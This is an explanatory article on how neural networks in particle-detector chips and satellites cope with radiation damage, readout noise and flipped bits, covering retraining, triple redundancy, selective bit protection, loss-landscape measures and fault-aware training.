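The network therefore has 14 inputs. Thirteen are sums of the charge along lines of pixels, which together give the cluster's profile in the bending direction, and the fourteenth is the position. The inputs feed 128 hidden units, which feed three outputs, one for particles above 0.2 GeV and one each for positive and negative particles below it, which bend in opposite directions. The network has 2,307 adjustable parameters. The version for the chip has 58 hidden units and uses a separate set of weights for each region of the sensor instead of the position input.

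Shekar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Sensor Co-design for smartpixels*, used the 128-unit network to study damage and noise. Two of their measures are

signal efficiency = share of clusters above 2 GeV that the network labels as high momentum

data reduction = share of all clusters that it labels as low momentum

Neither is enough alone, since a network that rejected everything would have a data reduction of 100% and a signal efficiency of zero. With undamaged, noiseless sensors of various shapes, signal efficiency was between 88% and 95% and data reduction between 27% and 33%. (Yoo and colleagues' higher figure of 54% to 75% is the saving in bandwidth, and includes clusters that don't belong to any reconstructed track.)

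### How radiation changes the shape

Particles crossing the silicon knock atoms out of place, and the resulting defects can trap charge on its way to the electrode. The damage accumulates over years, unlike a single-event upset, and is worst in the innermost layer.

Trapping distorts the shape of a cluster as well as making it fainter. Suppose that charge travels 100 micrometres on average before a defect captures it. Charge freed 20 micrometres from the electrode then has an 82% chance of reaching it, while charge freed 80 micrometres away has only a 45% chance. A slanted track frees charge close to the electrode in one pixel and far from it in the next, so one end of the cluster loses more than the other. A network that estimates slant from how the charge is divided among pixels can therefore estimate the wrong slant. Pixels whose charge falls below the detection threshold disappear from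 the cluster.

Operators can recover some of the charge by raising the voltage across the sensor, but this changes the shape of the charge cluster again. *Data Reduction in Sensor Frontends for Improved Physics Capabilities at Colliders* (Gray, 2025) explains that the charge then arrives faster, so the magnetic field has less time to push it sideways. This sideways movement, called Lorentz drift, normally spreads the cluster over more pixels and gives the network more information.

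Shekar and colleagues simulated two levels of radiation damage, the higher equivalent to about half the planned running of the upgraded collider, the High-Luminosity LHC. With the original weights, signal efficiency fell by about 30 to 60 percentage points, which would leave 30% to 60% from a starting value of around 90%. The rejected tracks would be lost permanently because the chip never sends them out. Operators would have little warning from the data rate, since a chip that discards good tracks also sends less data.

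After retraining at each damage level, signal efficiency stayed within 7 points of its original value and data reduction within 2 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the mismatch between the old weights and the new cluster shapes. The remaining loss is probably due to information that the damaged sensor no longer provides, as Gray suggests.

### Three sources of noise

The readout electronics add errors of their own, even in a new sensor. Shekar and colleagues divide them into three components, all measured in electrons:

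- Baseline fluctuation, Q_base: the amplifier's resting output varies with the size and timing of earlier signals.
- Threshold mismatch, Q_th: the charge needed to register a hit differs slightly from pixel to pixel.
- Equivalent noise charge, ENC: the amplifier's random noise, given as the charge that would produce a signal of the same size.

If the components are independent, their variances add, so the total is

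σ_noise = √(Q_base² + Q_th² + ENC²)

Circuit simulations gave 12 electrons for the baseline fluctuation, 50 to 60 for the mismatch and 55 for the amplifier noise. With a mismatch of 60, the total is √(144 + 3,600 + 3,025), or about 82 electrons. Because the terms are squared before they are added, the largest ones dominate. Removing the baseline fluctuation would lower the total by less than one electron, while halving the mismatch would lower it to about 64.

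The team added Gaussian noise of up to 100 electrons to the charge in each simulated pixel. They described the performance loss with the original weights as considerable. After retraining on noisy data, signal efficiency at 100 electrons was within 3 points of the noiseless result, and data reduction was within 6 points. They also combined noise with the heavier radiation damage for both the baseline sensor and one with the larger pixels planned for CMS.

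| Simulated condition | Signal efficiency after retraining | Data reduction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy damage, baseline sensor | Within 7 points | Within 2 points |
| Noise of 100 electrons, baseline sensor | Within 3 points | Within 6 points |
| Heavy damage and noise of 90 electrons, baseline sensor | Within 10 points | Within 9 points |
| Heavy damage and noise of 125 electrons, CMS sensor | Within 6 points | Within 4 points |

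The CMS sensor's larger pixels give a less accurate network to begin with, so its smaller losses in the last row do not make it the better choice.

One weakness of the noise model is that it combines threshold mismatch with the random noise, even though a pixel's threshold stays roughly the same from one collision to the next. This shortcut is reasonable if many chips share one set of weights, because the offsets vary from chip to chip. For a single chip, the model may be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on where the bad thresholds are.

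### Measurements on a real chip

Parpillon, Badea and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of a 28 nm smartpixels ASIC With On-Chip ML*, measured the noise on a prototype chip. The chip had no sensor attached, so they injected charge into the pixels. The amplifier noise was 54.6 electrons, very close to the simulated value, but the threshold mismatch was 78.2 electrons, well above its simulated value. Added in quadrature, these give about 95 electrons, which is still within the range that Shekar and colleagues had tested.

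A sensor would add noise because its capacitance loads the amplifier. Parpillon and colleagues expect about 88 electrons of amplifier noise with a sensor attached. Combined with the measured mismatch, the total would be about 118 electrons, beyond the range of the simulated noise test on the baseline sensor. They trace part of the mismatch to wiring faults in the prototype, which they plan to fix. If the mismatch fell to their design value of 45 electrons, the total would be about 99.

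The network on the chip gave the same answer as a digital simulation of its circuit for 99.06% of 150,000 test inputs, with the lowest charge threshold set at 1,000 electrons. This confirms that the logic works as designed but says nothing about whether the answers are right. For that, Parpillon (2026), in *Smartpixels*, a set of conference slides, gives the signal efficiency with simulated clusters injected into the chip:

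| Lowest charge threshold | Simulated network | Network on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 electrons | About 92% | About 90% |
| 700 electrons | About 94% | About 84% |
| 400 electrons | About 94% | About 71% |

Yoo and colleagues had chosen a threshold of 400 electrons because their noiseless simulations slightly favoured a low threshold, which keeps the faint edges of a cluster. On the real chip, the lowest threshold clearly performed worst. The test equipment may explain some of this, since Parpillon and colleagues report that noise at low thresholds made the network's output change too fast for their equipment to capture reliably. The conflict between keeping faint signals and rejecting noise will worsen as sensors age, because damaged sensors deliver less charge, which calls for a lower threshold, and are also noisier, which calls for a higher one.

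Laboratory tests also give some support for retraining. At a threshold of 1,000 electrons, the chip had a signal efficiency of 78.9% with weights trained on noiseless simulation and 87.6% with weights trained on simulation with added noise. It rejected almost exactly the same share of particles below 2 GeV in both cases. This is the best evidence so far that retraining works outside a simulation, because only the weights changed and the hardware stayed the same. Still, Parpillon does not explain why the chip reached about 90% at the same threshold in the other test, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

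### One faulty pixel

A single dead or masked pixel should do much less harm than noise or radiation damage. The simulated area has 273 pixels (21 × 13). If a cluster covers six of them, a randomly chosen pixel falls inside it about 2% of the time, so even a network that failed in every such case would lose only about 2 percentage points on average.

This estimate does not cover an optimised pixel attack, which would search for the most harmful pixel in each cluster. Such an attack would probably be weaker here than on galaxy images, because one pixel can only change a sum by a limited amount. The chip records each pixel's charge as one of four levels before adding it to the charges of other pixels in the same line.

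A pixel that fires constantly would probably do more harm than a missing one, but operators could mask it and retrain the network without it. Parpillon lists resilience to faulty pixels as one advantage of rewritable weights.

### What retraining requires

Retraining helps only if the chip can load new weights. The smartpixels chip stores its weights in registers that operators can rewrite, but a particle strike can also change a stored value.

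Making a network rewritable takes more circuitry in some designs than in others. *Reconfigurable On-Chip AI for Particle Physics Detectors with Logic Neural Networks* (Bileska, Gerlach and colleagues, 2026) replaced the arithmetic of an ordinary network with a fixed circuit of learned logic gates. The fixed circuit had similar accuracy and used about one-nineteenth of the circuitry. But retraining changes the gates, and making every gate rewritable increased the circuit about 17-fold, which would cancel most of the reduction. With only three layers rewritable, the network kept 99% of the fully retrained accuracy, and its circuit was 37% of the size of the fully rewritable one, or about six times the size of the fixed one.

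They used the project's simulated data for damaged sensors, so their work checks Shekar and colleagues' result with a different kind of network. The fixed circuit got worse on damaged sensors, and full retraining restored its accuracy. They also used one level of damage to choose which gates to make rewritable for another level. This worked no better than making whole layers rewritable without knowing the damage, so designers may not need to predict the damage before building the chip.

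Retraining a network for a damaged sensor requires knowing the amount of damage. In both studies, the training and test data came from the same simulation, so the network was trained on exactly the damage it was tested on. A real sensor may have received a different dose from the simulated one, or run at a different temperature. The dose also varies across the detector, so one set of weights may not suit every sensor. Neither study reports how much accuracy a network loses if it is retrained for the wrong amount of damage, which is probably the most important missing number for an operating experiment.

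Training on real clusters would avoid this problem, but those clusters need labels. Physicists can label a cluster when they can use other detector layers to reconstruct the particle's whole track and measure its momentum. According to Yoo and colleagues, only about 40% of the clusters in the innermost CMS layer belonged to such a track in one 2022 run. The clusters that the filter discards also never leave the chip, so if sensor damage makes the network reject good tracks, the new training data will lack those examples. To collect them, operators would need to switch off the filter now and then, or let a small random sample through.

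The project's next network may depend even more on accurate retraining. In *On-chip probabilistic inference for charged-particle tracking at the sensor edge*, Dickinson, Weiss and colleagues (2026) trained it on simulated pixel clusters to estimate a particle's position and angle. As with the masses of galaxy clusters, a small change in the input could bias every estimate. Weiss (2025) reports in *Smartpixels* that realistic readout noise made an earlier version significantly worse.

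All the results on radiation damage come from simulation. In May 2026, Parpillon said the first laboratory test was still to come. In that test, researchers would inject extra leakage current into the chip to imitate an irradiated sensor, then retrain the network. Tests with a sensor attached, in a particle beam and after real irradiation, also have yet to be done. Parpillon expected the next, larger chips in early 2027.

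## Neural networks on detector chips: noisy inputs and flipped bits

Particle strikes can corrupt the weights stored on the smartpixels chip. CMS faces the same risk on a larger scale with ECON-T, a chip for the endcap calorimeter it is building for the High-Luminosity LHC. The calorimeter will have more than six million channels and, according to *Functional Verification for Endcap Concentrator ASICs in the High-Granularity Calorimeter Upgrade* (2024), more than 20,000 ECON-T chips. The chips will sit inside the detector, where *FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) puts the radiation at about 1,000 times that in space.

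### Compressing a sensor's energy pattern

The trigger needs calorimeter data from every bunch crossing, 40 million times a second. Hoff (2022) reports in *Design and first test results of the CMS HGCAL ECON-T ASIC* that each ECON-T chip handles 15.36 gigabits a second. The outgoing links cannot carry that much, and many experiments have the same problem. In *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics*, Gonski, Ott and colleagues (2026) consider it no longer technically or economically feasible to record everything.

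A small neural network on the chip can do the compression, with some loss of detail. Di Guglielmo, Fahim and colleagues (2021), in *A reconfigurable neural network ASIC for detector front-end data compression*, describe its design. One sensor module produces 48 energy readings of 7 bits each, or 336 bits per crossing, and the chip has to reduce them to between 48 and 144 bits:

1. The chip adds up the 48 readings and divides each one by the total. It sends the total separately, so the network only has to encode the pattern.
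2. A convolutional layer applies eight small filters to the pattern, which gives 128 numbers.
3. A dense layer, in which every output depends on all 128 numbers, reduces them to 16 numbers of up to 9 bits.

The network has 2,288 weights and accepts a new pattern every 25 nanoseconds. During training it is half of an autoencoder, like the one that monitors the existing CMS calorimeter, and a second network learns to reconstruct the 48 readings from the 16 numbers. Di Guglielmo and colleagues do not expect the trigger to reconstruct every pattern in practice, because its processors lack the capacity. They use reconstruction accuracy as a proxy for how much useful information the 16 numbers retain, so the errors below do not directly measure the quality of trigger decisions.

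Earth mover's distance (EMD) measures the compression error by treating the energy pattern as piles of earth and calculating the work needed to turn one pattern into another. Work is the amount of energy moved times the distance. Suppose a sensor recorded 60% of its energy in one cell and 40% in the next. If the decompressed copy shows 40% and 60%, a fifth of the energy has to move by one cell, and the EMD is 0.2. If the copy instead puts that fifth five cells away, the EMD is 1.0. A cell-by-cell comparison would give the same error in both cases, although the second copy puts the energy much farther from where it belongs.

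General-purpose lossy compressors often guarantee a maximum error for each value, but this network only keeps the typical error low. CMS can also run the chip without the network. *ECON-T and ECON-D* (Bergamin, Ceresa and colleagues, 2025) describes five algorithms in the production version. Apart from the network and a test mode, they are simple rules, such as sending only the readings above a threshold.

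### Six-bit weights

Ordinary software usually stores each weight in 32 bits. The ECON-T design uses 6, because every extra bit takes up space on the chip and makes the multiplying circuits larger. Storing numbers with few bits, called quantization, limits each weight to a small set of values. Rounding the weights after training can badly damage a network. Quantization-aware training rounds them during training, so the network can adjust to the rounding errors. Di Guglielmo and colleagues cite an earlier study of another LHC trigger task, in which a network rounded after training needed 14 bits per weight to keep its accuracy, while one trained with rounding needed only 6. They estimate that the 14-bit version would take up more than four times the chip area.

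The harm from a flipped bit depends on its position. In the version Weng and colleagues tested, the six bits of a weight stand for −2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the weight is the sum of the values whose bits are 1. The code 000101 means 1/4 + 1/16, or 0.3125. The table shows what happens when a particle flips one of its bits.

| Flipped bit | New code | New weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
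| −2 (the sign bit) | 100101 | −1.6875 | −2 |
| 1 | 010101 | 1.3125 | +1 |
| 1/2 | 001101 | 0.8125 | +0.5 |
| 1/4 | 000001 | 0.0625 | −0.25 |
| 1/8 | 000111 | 0.4375 | +0.125 |
| 1/16 | 000100 | 0.25 | −0.0625 |

In a six-bit weight, flipping the highest bit changes the value 32 times as much as flipping the lowest, but still by only 2. In the usual 32-bit format, one flip can turn 0.3125 into about 10³⁸.

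Weng and colleagues flipped each of the 12,720 weight bits in this network, one at a time, and measured the EMD on 20,000 inputs. The sign bits make up one sixth of all bits but caused 71% of the total change in error. The EMD was 1.10 without faults, and the average sign-bit flip, calculated from their totals, changed it by only about 0.02. Most single flips are therefore nearly harmless, and the danger comes from a small number of bits.

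Weng, Meza and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriFI*, found many cases where a lower bit mattered more than a higher one in the same weight, so position alone does not identify the bits that matter most. One reason is the ReLU step after each layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a flip in a high bit makes an already negative sum more negative, the output is still zero, while a flip in a lower bit that raises the sum might make it positive and change the output.

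### Three copies and a vote

A bit flip in one of the numbers passing through the network spoils only one result, because new data replace that number 25 nanoseconds later. A flipped weight stays wrong until the next refresh. Weng and colleagues assume a refresh every four hours, so the chip could compress up to 576 billion patterns with the wrong weight.

ECON-T protects its weights with triple modular redundancy. The chip stores three copies of each bit, and a voting circuit outputs the value that at least two of them share. If each copy has an independent chance p of being wrong, the vote fails with probability

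3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

so a one-in-a-thousand chance of error falls to about three in a million. The two extra copies cost 200% more storage, and the voting circuits take up space too.

At each clock pulse, the weight registers feed the majority value back into all three copies, which repairs a single flip before a second is likely to occur. Voting alone would not be enough over four hours, because a second copy might flip while the first was still wrong. The registers that hold passing data use a simpler version without the feedback, since their contents last only one cycle.

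Tests in a proton beam suggest that this works. Bergamin and colleagues exposed prototype and production chips to about four times the particle dose expected over the life of the upgraded collider. At the flip rate they measured, each stored copy of a bit should have flipped about ten times on average, yet they found no configuration errors.

The same measurement also suggests that the flip rate in the FKeras study is too high. Weng and colleagues assumed one flip every 15 seconds, or 960 per chip in four hours. Bergamin and colleagues give a preliminary figure of 2.0 to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ flips per bit for each particle per square centimetre, and a maximum flux of 3 million particles per square centimetre per second. At that flux, a chip with 13,728 unprotected weight bits would have only 12 to 15 flips in four hours. The chips still need protection at this rate, because 20,000 unprotected chips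 would together have up to 300,000 flipped weight bits every four hours.

### FKeras and the cost of protection

If some bits hardly matter, designers could save space by triplicating only the others. FKeras is a program that helps find the bits that matter. Testing every bit by flipping it gives an exact answer but takes a long time for a large network, so FKeras first estimates which weights are most sensitive.

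The estimate uses the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. (The loss is the error that training tries to reduce.) In a direction of strong curvature, a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. The eigenvectors vᵢ of the Hessian are its main directions of curvature, and the eigenvalues λᵢ are the curvatures along them. FKeras takes the k largest and computes a score for every weight:

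s = λ₁(v₁·θ)v₁ + … + λₖ(vₖ·θ)vₖ

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and s is a list with one score per weight. The program then ranks the highest bits of all the weights by these scores, followed by the second-highest bits, and so on.

For the six-bit network, Weng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 (1 means the same order) between this ranking and the exact one. Ranking high bits before low ones gave 0.57, so the Hessian adds little overall, but it helps decide which of the many sign bits to test first.

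They applied the method to three ECON-T designs and counted a bit as sensitive if flipping it raised the average error at all. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, show how many bits the chip would have to store.

| Design | Weight bits | Sensitive bits | Stored if all bits have three copies | Stored if only sensitive bits do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,240 | 10,240 (100%) | 30,720 | 30,720 |
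| Medium | 12,720 | 8,080 (63.5%) | 38,160 | 28,880 |
| Large | 61,344 | about 4,020 (6.55%) | 184,032 | about 69,400 |

Weng and colleagues ask whether it is better to build a small network with full protection or a large one with little. The large network compressed most accurately, with an EMD of 0.81 against 1.10 for the medium one, and the small network was the least accurate. But even with selective protection, the large network needs more than twice as many bits as the small one, and it also needs more circuitry for its arithmetic. The medium network looks like the best compromise, since it is more accurate than the small one and selective protection would bring its storage slightly below the small network's.

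The 6.55% figure probably reflects spare capacity as much as robustness. If flipping a weight's bits never raises the error on 20,000 inputs, that weight may contribute little to the network's output. Designers might be able to remove many such weights, which would make the network smaller and raise the share of sensitive bits without changing their number.

Larger networks do not always have a smaller share of sensitive bits. Weng and colleagues also tested a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, and 83% of its 459,520 weight bits were sensitive. That test was stricter, since a bit counted as sensitive if flipping it caused even one of 8,313 images to be newly misclassified. The three ECON-T designs differ in their layers and bits per weight as well as in size, so they are weak evidence for a general rule about size.

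Selective protection also worked against multiple flips at once. The team flipped 960 random bits of the medium network in each of 14,000 trials. Protecting only the 63.5% of bits that mattered when flipped individually prevented every error, even though roughly 350 unprotected bits flipped in each trial. Designers could also train the network to tolerate flips, an approach more common for satellites.

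### Flat and steep loss landscapes

Triplication does not protect a chip against noisy inputs. In a 2025 study, Baldi and colleagues imitated dead and hot pixels with random extreme values. They also looked for a property of the trained network that would predict its resistance to both noise and flipped bits.

Baldi and colleagues tested ECON-T and a network that reads camera images of the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device that confines plasma with magnetic fields. Instabilities can distort the plasma and damage the machine. The network estimates the size and phase of one such distortion so that a controller can correct it through magnetic coils. The study covered only the size estimate.

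They describe each network by its loss landscape, the loss L(θ) as a function of all the weights θ. Training moves the weights downhill until they settle in a valley. A small change in the weights should hardly raise the loss in a wide, flat valley but should raise it sharply in a narrow one.

The trace of the Hessian H measures how steep the valley is. It is the sum of the curvatures along each weight:

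tr(H) = ∂²L/∂θ₁² + … + ∂²L/∂θₙ²

A short calculation shows why it might predict robustness. At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero, so a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ. If δ is random, with an independent error of standard deviation s in each weight, then

average rise in loss ≈ ½ s² tr(H)

This applies only to small random errors in the weights. A flipped sign bit can change a weight by more than the weight's own magnitude, and noise in the inputs does not change the weights.

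Mode connectivity looks at a wider area. It asks whether two copies of a network, trained from different random starts, lie in the same valley or have a ridge between them. Let θ′ and θ″ be their weights. The team trained a third set of weights, θ₁, which bends a path between the two:

γ(t) = (1 − t)² θ′ + 2t(1 − t) θ₁ + t² θ″

As t goes from 0 to 1, the path runs from the first copy to the second. The program computes the loss at 60 points along it and finds the point t* where the loss differs most from the average of the two ends. The mode connectivity is

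mc = ½ [L(θ′) + L(θ″)] − L(γ(t*))

If both copies have a loss of 0.10 and the loss rises to 0.25 between them, mc is −0.15. A negative value indicates a barrier, and a value near zero means the copies are well connected. A positive value means the loss falls below that of the two ends somewhere along the path, so the original training stopped too early.

### Two penalties

Baldi and colleagues trained three versions of each network. Two had a term added to the loss to make the network less sensitive, and the third did not.

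Jacobian regularization penalises the network's response to small changes in its inputs. The Jacobian J is a table of derivatives, where the entry Jᵢⱼ is the change in output i per unit of change in input j. The penalty is

δ ‖J‖²_F = δ × (sum of all Jᵢⱼ²)

where δ now stands for the strength of the penalty. Small independent noise of standard deviation σ in the inputs changes the outputs by an average squared distance of about σ²‖J‖²_F, so the penalty targets exactly this kind of noise.

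Orthogonal regularization acts on the weights instead. For a layer with weight matrix W, the penalty is

δ ‖WᵀW − I‖_F

where I is the identity matrix. It is zero when the columns of W have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. If each column holds the weights for one output, such a layer cannot make a disturbance longer. Suppose two outputs both copy the same input. An error of 1 in that input then appears twice, and the output error has length √2. With perpendicular weights of length 1, it could never exceed 1.

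### Results at 3 to 12 bits

The team trained every version three times at each precision from 3 to 12 bits per weight. They tested the networks on clean inputs, inputs with Gaussian noise, and inputs with salt-and-pepper noise (random extreme values). In a fourth test, they flipped the five bits that FKeras ranked as most sensitive.

For ECON-T, orthogonal regularization gave the best protection against both kinds of noise and, at most precisions, against flipped bits. The landscape was also flatter and had no significant barriers. However, this version was less accurate on clean data, and Baldi and colleagues concede that the drop in accuracy may be unacceptable for some uses. Jacobian regularization barely reduced accuracy on clean data but protected less well. For the fusion network, the penalties helped against noise only at high precision.

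An earlier paper from an overlapping group, *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* (Baldi, Campos and colleagues, 2024), proposed Jacobian regularization for ECON-T instead, after testing it at different strengths with 5% noise. The two results are compatible because the 2024 paper did not include orthogonal regularization, so it could not show which penalty worked better. Still, a team that relied on the 2024 paper would have chosen the weaker protection.

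The flipped-bit test is deliberately a worst case. In ECON-T, flipping the single most sensitive bit did far more damage than flipping 100 random ones. With 15 random flips among 13,728 unprotected bits, the chance of hitting any of the five most sensitive bits is about 0.5%. That would still affect about 100 of 20,000 chips every four hours, so those five bits are the ones to protect first.

### Does flatness predict robustness?

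Baldi and colleagues report a strong correlation between gentle landscapes and robustness but give no correlation coefficient. Readers can check their results by seeing whether each measure changes in the same direction as the damage when precision increases. The table leaves out the lowest precisions, where rounding causes large errors.

| Network | Fault | Damage at higher precision | Hessian trace | Barriers |
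|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECON-T | Noisy inputs | More | Higher | More |
| ECON-T | Flipped bits | More | Higher | More |
| Fusion | Noisy inputs | More | Higher | Fewer |
| Fusion | Flipped bits | Less | Higher | Fewer |

For ECON-T, both measures correctly predict robustness. For the fusion network, the trace correctly predicts robustness only to noise, and the barriers only to flipped bits. The trace also fails in a comparison at high precision, where the fusion network without a penalty had the flattest valley but resisted noise less well than the versions with a penalty.

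Baldi and colleagues explain that last result with another measure, which compares the outputs of networks trained from different starting points. The outputs differed widely in the version without a penalty, which the researchers take as a sign of obstacles in the landscape. They may be right, but with several measures available, at least one is likely to fit any result after the fact. They present the method as a way to find robust designs without testing each one. To use it that way, an engineer would need to know beforehand which measure to trust for each network and fault, and the study gives no rule for this.

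Even for ECON-T, the agreement does not show that flatness causes robustness. Precision changed both the loss landscape and the damage, so the two could be correlated without either affecting the other. Besides flattening the landscape, the orthogonal penalty directly limits how much each layer can amplify a disturbance. That limit alone could explain the resistance to noise, with the flatter landscape as a side effect.

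The trace also depends on scale, a weakness it shares with the latent distances in the galaxy networks. In a network with ReLU steps, doubling the weights and constants of one layer and halving the weights of the next changes neither the outputs nor the resistance to noisy inputs. But it divides the curvature along the first layer's weights by four and multiplies the curvature along the second layer's weights by four, so the trace can change a lot. Scale does matter for flipped bits, because a flip of fixed size changes a larger weight by a smaller fraction.

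The 2024 paper was more cautious and said that the extent of the correlation and any causal link "still need to be understood". A better test would compare networks with the same precision and error on clean data but different curvature. For networks as small as ECON-T, engineers can measure the damage directly instead of predicting it, as Weng and colleagues did when they flipped every bit. Landscape measures would be more valuable for networks too large for such a test, or when nobody knows what kind of noise to expect.

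## Satellites: radiation faults in on-board image analysis

Most builders of small satellites buy an ordinary commercial processor and have to work with whatever protection it has, unlike the designers of ECON-T, who could build their own chip and store every weight three times.

### Sorting images in orbit

A satellite's camera can record far more data than its radio link can send to the ground, and many of the pictures show mostly cloud. A neural network on board can discard the cloudy ones before transmission. *Machine Learning in Space* (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024) names Φ-Sat-1, a 2020 European Space Agency (ESA) mission, as a pioneering example. It sent down only images with less than 70% cloud cover. Its successor, Φsat-2, sorts images similarly from an orbit 510 kilometres up, according to ESA's *New satellite demonstrates the power of AI for Earth observation*.

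A clear image that the satellite deletes as cloudy is lost, while a cloudy image that it sends down only wastes some bandwidth. The Φ-Sat-1 network described in *CloudScout* was therefore required to keep false positives (clear images marked as cloudy) to at most 1.2%, as well as reach an accuracy of at least 85%. It also had to fit into 5 MB so that operators could send up a new version over the slow uplink. For Φsat-2, ESA first planned to release only the results of the on-board processing, but its *Phsat 2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* reports that users now get less-processed images too, which should make mistakes by the on-board software easier to find.

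Commercial chips are cheaper than radiation-hardened ones and often faster. *ESupNNet* (2026) notes that hardened hardware is usually some generations behind. But commercial chips have a shorter life in space, because radiation damage builds up. Lange and colleagues cite a test that put the lifetime of the NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a popular commercial board, at two years at most in low Earth orbit. Single-event upsets are a separate problem and can corrupt a model on its first day in space.

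### Upset rates

Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-NEureka*, cite a rate of 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ upsets per bit per day for a commercial memory chip in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, when the Sun is quiet. A model with 10 million weights of 8 bits each occupies 80 million bits, so the expected number is

80,000,000 × 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.37 upsets per day

or about one every 2.7 days. The table applies the other rates they cite to the same model.

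| Conditions | Upsets per bit per day | Upsets per day in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.04 |
| Geostationary orbit, quiet Sun | 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.37 |
| Geostationary orbit, extreme solar event | up to 10⁻² | up to 800,000 |

Low orbits are safer because the Earth's magnetic field deflects many of the particles. At the low-orbit rate, a network that filled Φ-Sat-1's 5 MB would have one upset about every 50 days. An extreme solar event could flip up to 1% of all bits in a day.

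The upset rate also depends on the chip. The geostationary figure comes from memory with an insulating layer under its transistors, which makes it more resistant to radiation than ordinary silicon, so many commercial chips probably have higher rates. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) uses a rate of about 10⁻⁶ for low orbit, which is 2,000 times the rate in the table and would mean 80 upsets a day in the example model. Newer chips run at lower voltages, so less charge can flip a bit, but their memory cells are also smaller and so less likely to be hit. These effects partly cancel for a single bit, but a newer chip still tends to have more upsets in total because it holds more bits and one particle is more likely to flip several neighbouring ones.

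Most upsets don't change the output. When Tedeschi and colleagues simulated faults in an unprotected accelerator (a chip for running neural networks), only about 7% led to a wrong result. Some faults hit idle circuits or values the chip is about to overwrite, and others change a number too little to matter. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (Greco, Cena and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that detects faults in a spacecraft's power system. The network stores each weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale) and 23 for the mantissa (the digits). Flipping one low mantissa bit in 10% of the stored values in every layer did no measurable harm, but flipping the top exponent bit could turn a weight into infinity and crash the calculation.

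### Cloud detectors with simulated faults

To find out how far earlier research had allowed for such faults, Lange and colleagues screened 362 documents and kept 63 papers on machine learning aboard satellites. Of these, 29 never mentioned radiation, and only three tested a way to make the model more robust to the space environment. Seven papers reported results from orbit but had no radiation-free comparison, so they could not show how much harm the radiation had done. Some robustness studies used handwritten digits instead of satellite images.

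The criticism seems fair, although counting words is a crude measure of attention to a problem. The search also missed some relevant work, including a detailed beam test that Lange and colleagues acknowledge leaving out.

For their own experiment, they trained three copies of a U-Net, the design deepCR uses to find particle hits, to mark cloudy pixels in satellite images. Their industrial partner flies networks of this type. Accuracy averaged 88.9% on the full test set and 91.1% on the 50 images used for the fault tests. They tried two existing fault-injection programs, but one lacked instructions for neural networks and the other failed while converting their model, so they changed the weights and images directly.

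| Simulated fault | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| One flipped exponent bit | Mostly negligible, with the largest losses in the first and last layers |
| One flipped sign bit | Smaller losses, only in the first layers |
| One flipped mantissa bit | Negligible, and sometimes a slight gain |
| Hot pixels (some pixels too bright) | Mild, even as their number grew |
| Dark current (a fixed pattern of noise) | Clear losses as the noise grew |
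| Radiation streaks (a run of pixels with the same wrong value) | Clear losses as the streaks grew |

An earlier study reported that flipping 700 bits reduced a digit classifier to guessing. Lange and colleagues' industrial partners thought so many flips were unlikely even in space, and the rates above support this view. At 0.37 upsets a day, the example model would take about five years to collect 700 flips if nobody reloaded its weights in that time.

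The bit-flip results come from 19,800 trials, with the same number in every layer. In orbit, a large layer would receive more flips than a small one, so the average over these trials differs from the average for a random upset. Each weight was stored in 32 bits. A satellite that stores each weight in 8 bits would avoid the worst of these errors, because a flip can't move a weight outside a small range.

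Lange and colleagues contrast the mild effect of hot pixels with one-pixel attacks and conclude that natural faults need different treatment. The galaxy studies support this, but the tasks also differ. A cloud detector labels every pixel separately, so a hot pixel probably spoils only the labels around it, while an attack on a galaxy classifier changes the single label for the whole image. The experiment shows which faults to worry about, but it did not tie their severity to time in orbit, so an operator could not use it to predict when a camera's images will become too poor for the network.

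### Fault-aware training

Fault-aware training extends the idea behind sensor-dropout from missing inputs to flipped bits. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, tested it with several upsets in each run of the network. Training works as follows:

1. The program rounds the inputs, weights and outputs of each layer to 8-bit integers. A value x becomes q = round(x/s), limited to the range −128 to 127, where s is the step size.
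2. Before each run, it picks a fixed number of bits at random from the whole network, including the values that pass between layers.
3. During the run, it flips each chosen bit when the calculation reaches it, then converts the integers back to ordinary numbers by multiplying by s.
4. It compares the network's answer with the correct label and adjusts the weights as in normal training.

With a step size of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37, or 00100101 in binary. Flipping the second bit from the left turns 37 into 101, so the network uses a weight of 1.01 in that run. The next run has different flips, so the network learns not to depend too heavily on any one number.

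Inside each layer, the chip adds up many products in a 32-bit register called an accumulator. The sums usually need only some of those bits, and flipping one of the highest bits can change a sum by a billion steps. Errors of this size made the training unstable. Vinck and colleagues therefore trained without errors in the accumulators or the 32-bit constants and assumed that hardware would protect both.

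The tests used a small network on handwritten digits and a larger one, MobileNetV2, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. With a 1% loss of accuracy allowed, the specially trained digit network could tolerate over 50% more bit flips per run than an ordinary one, and MobileNetV2 could tolerate three times as many. The training did not change accuracy when there were no faults.

These gains may be somewhat optimistic, because the number of flips in training always matched the number in the test. A network on a satellite has to work with no flips on most days and a great many during a solar storm. The study also did not cover particles that flip several bits at once.

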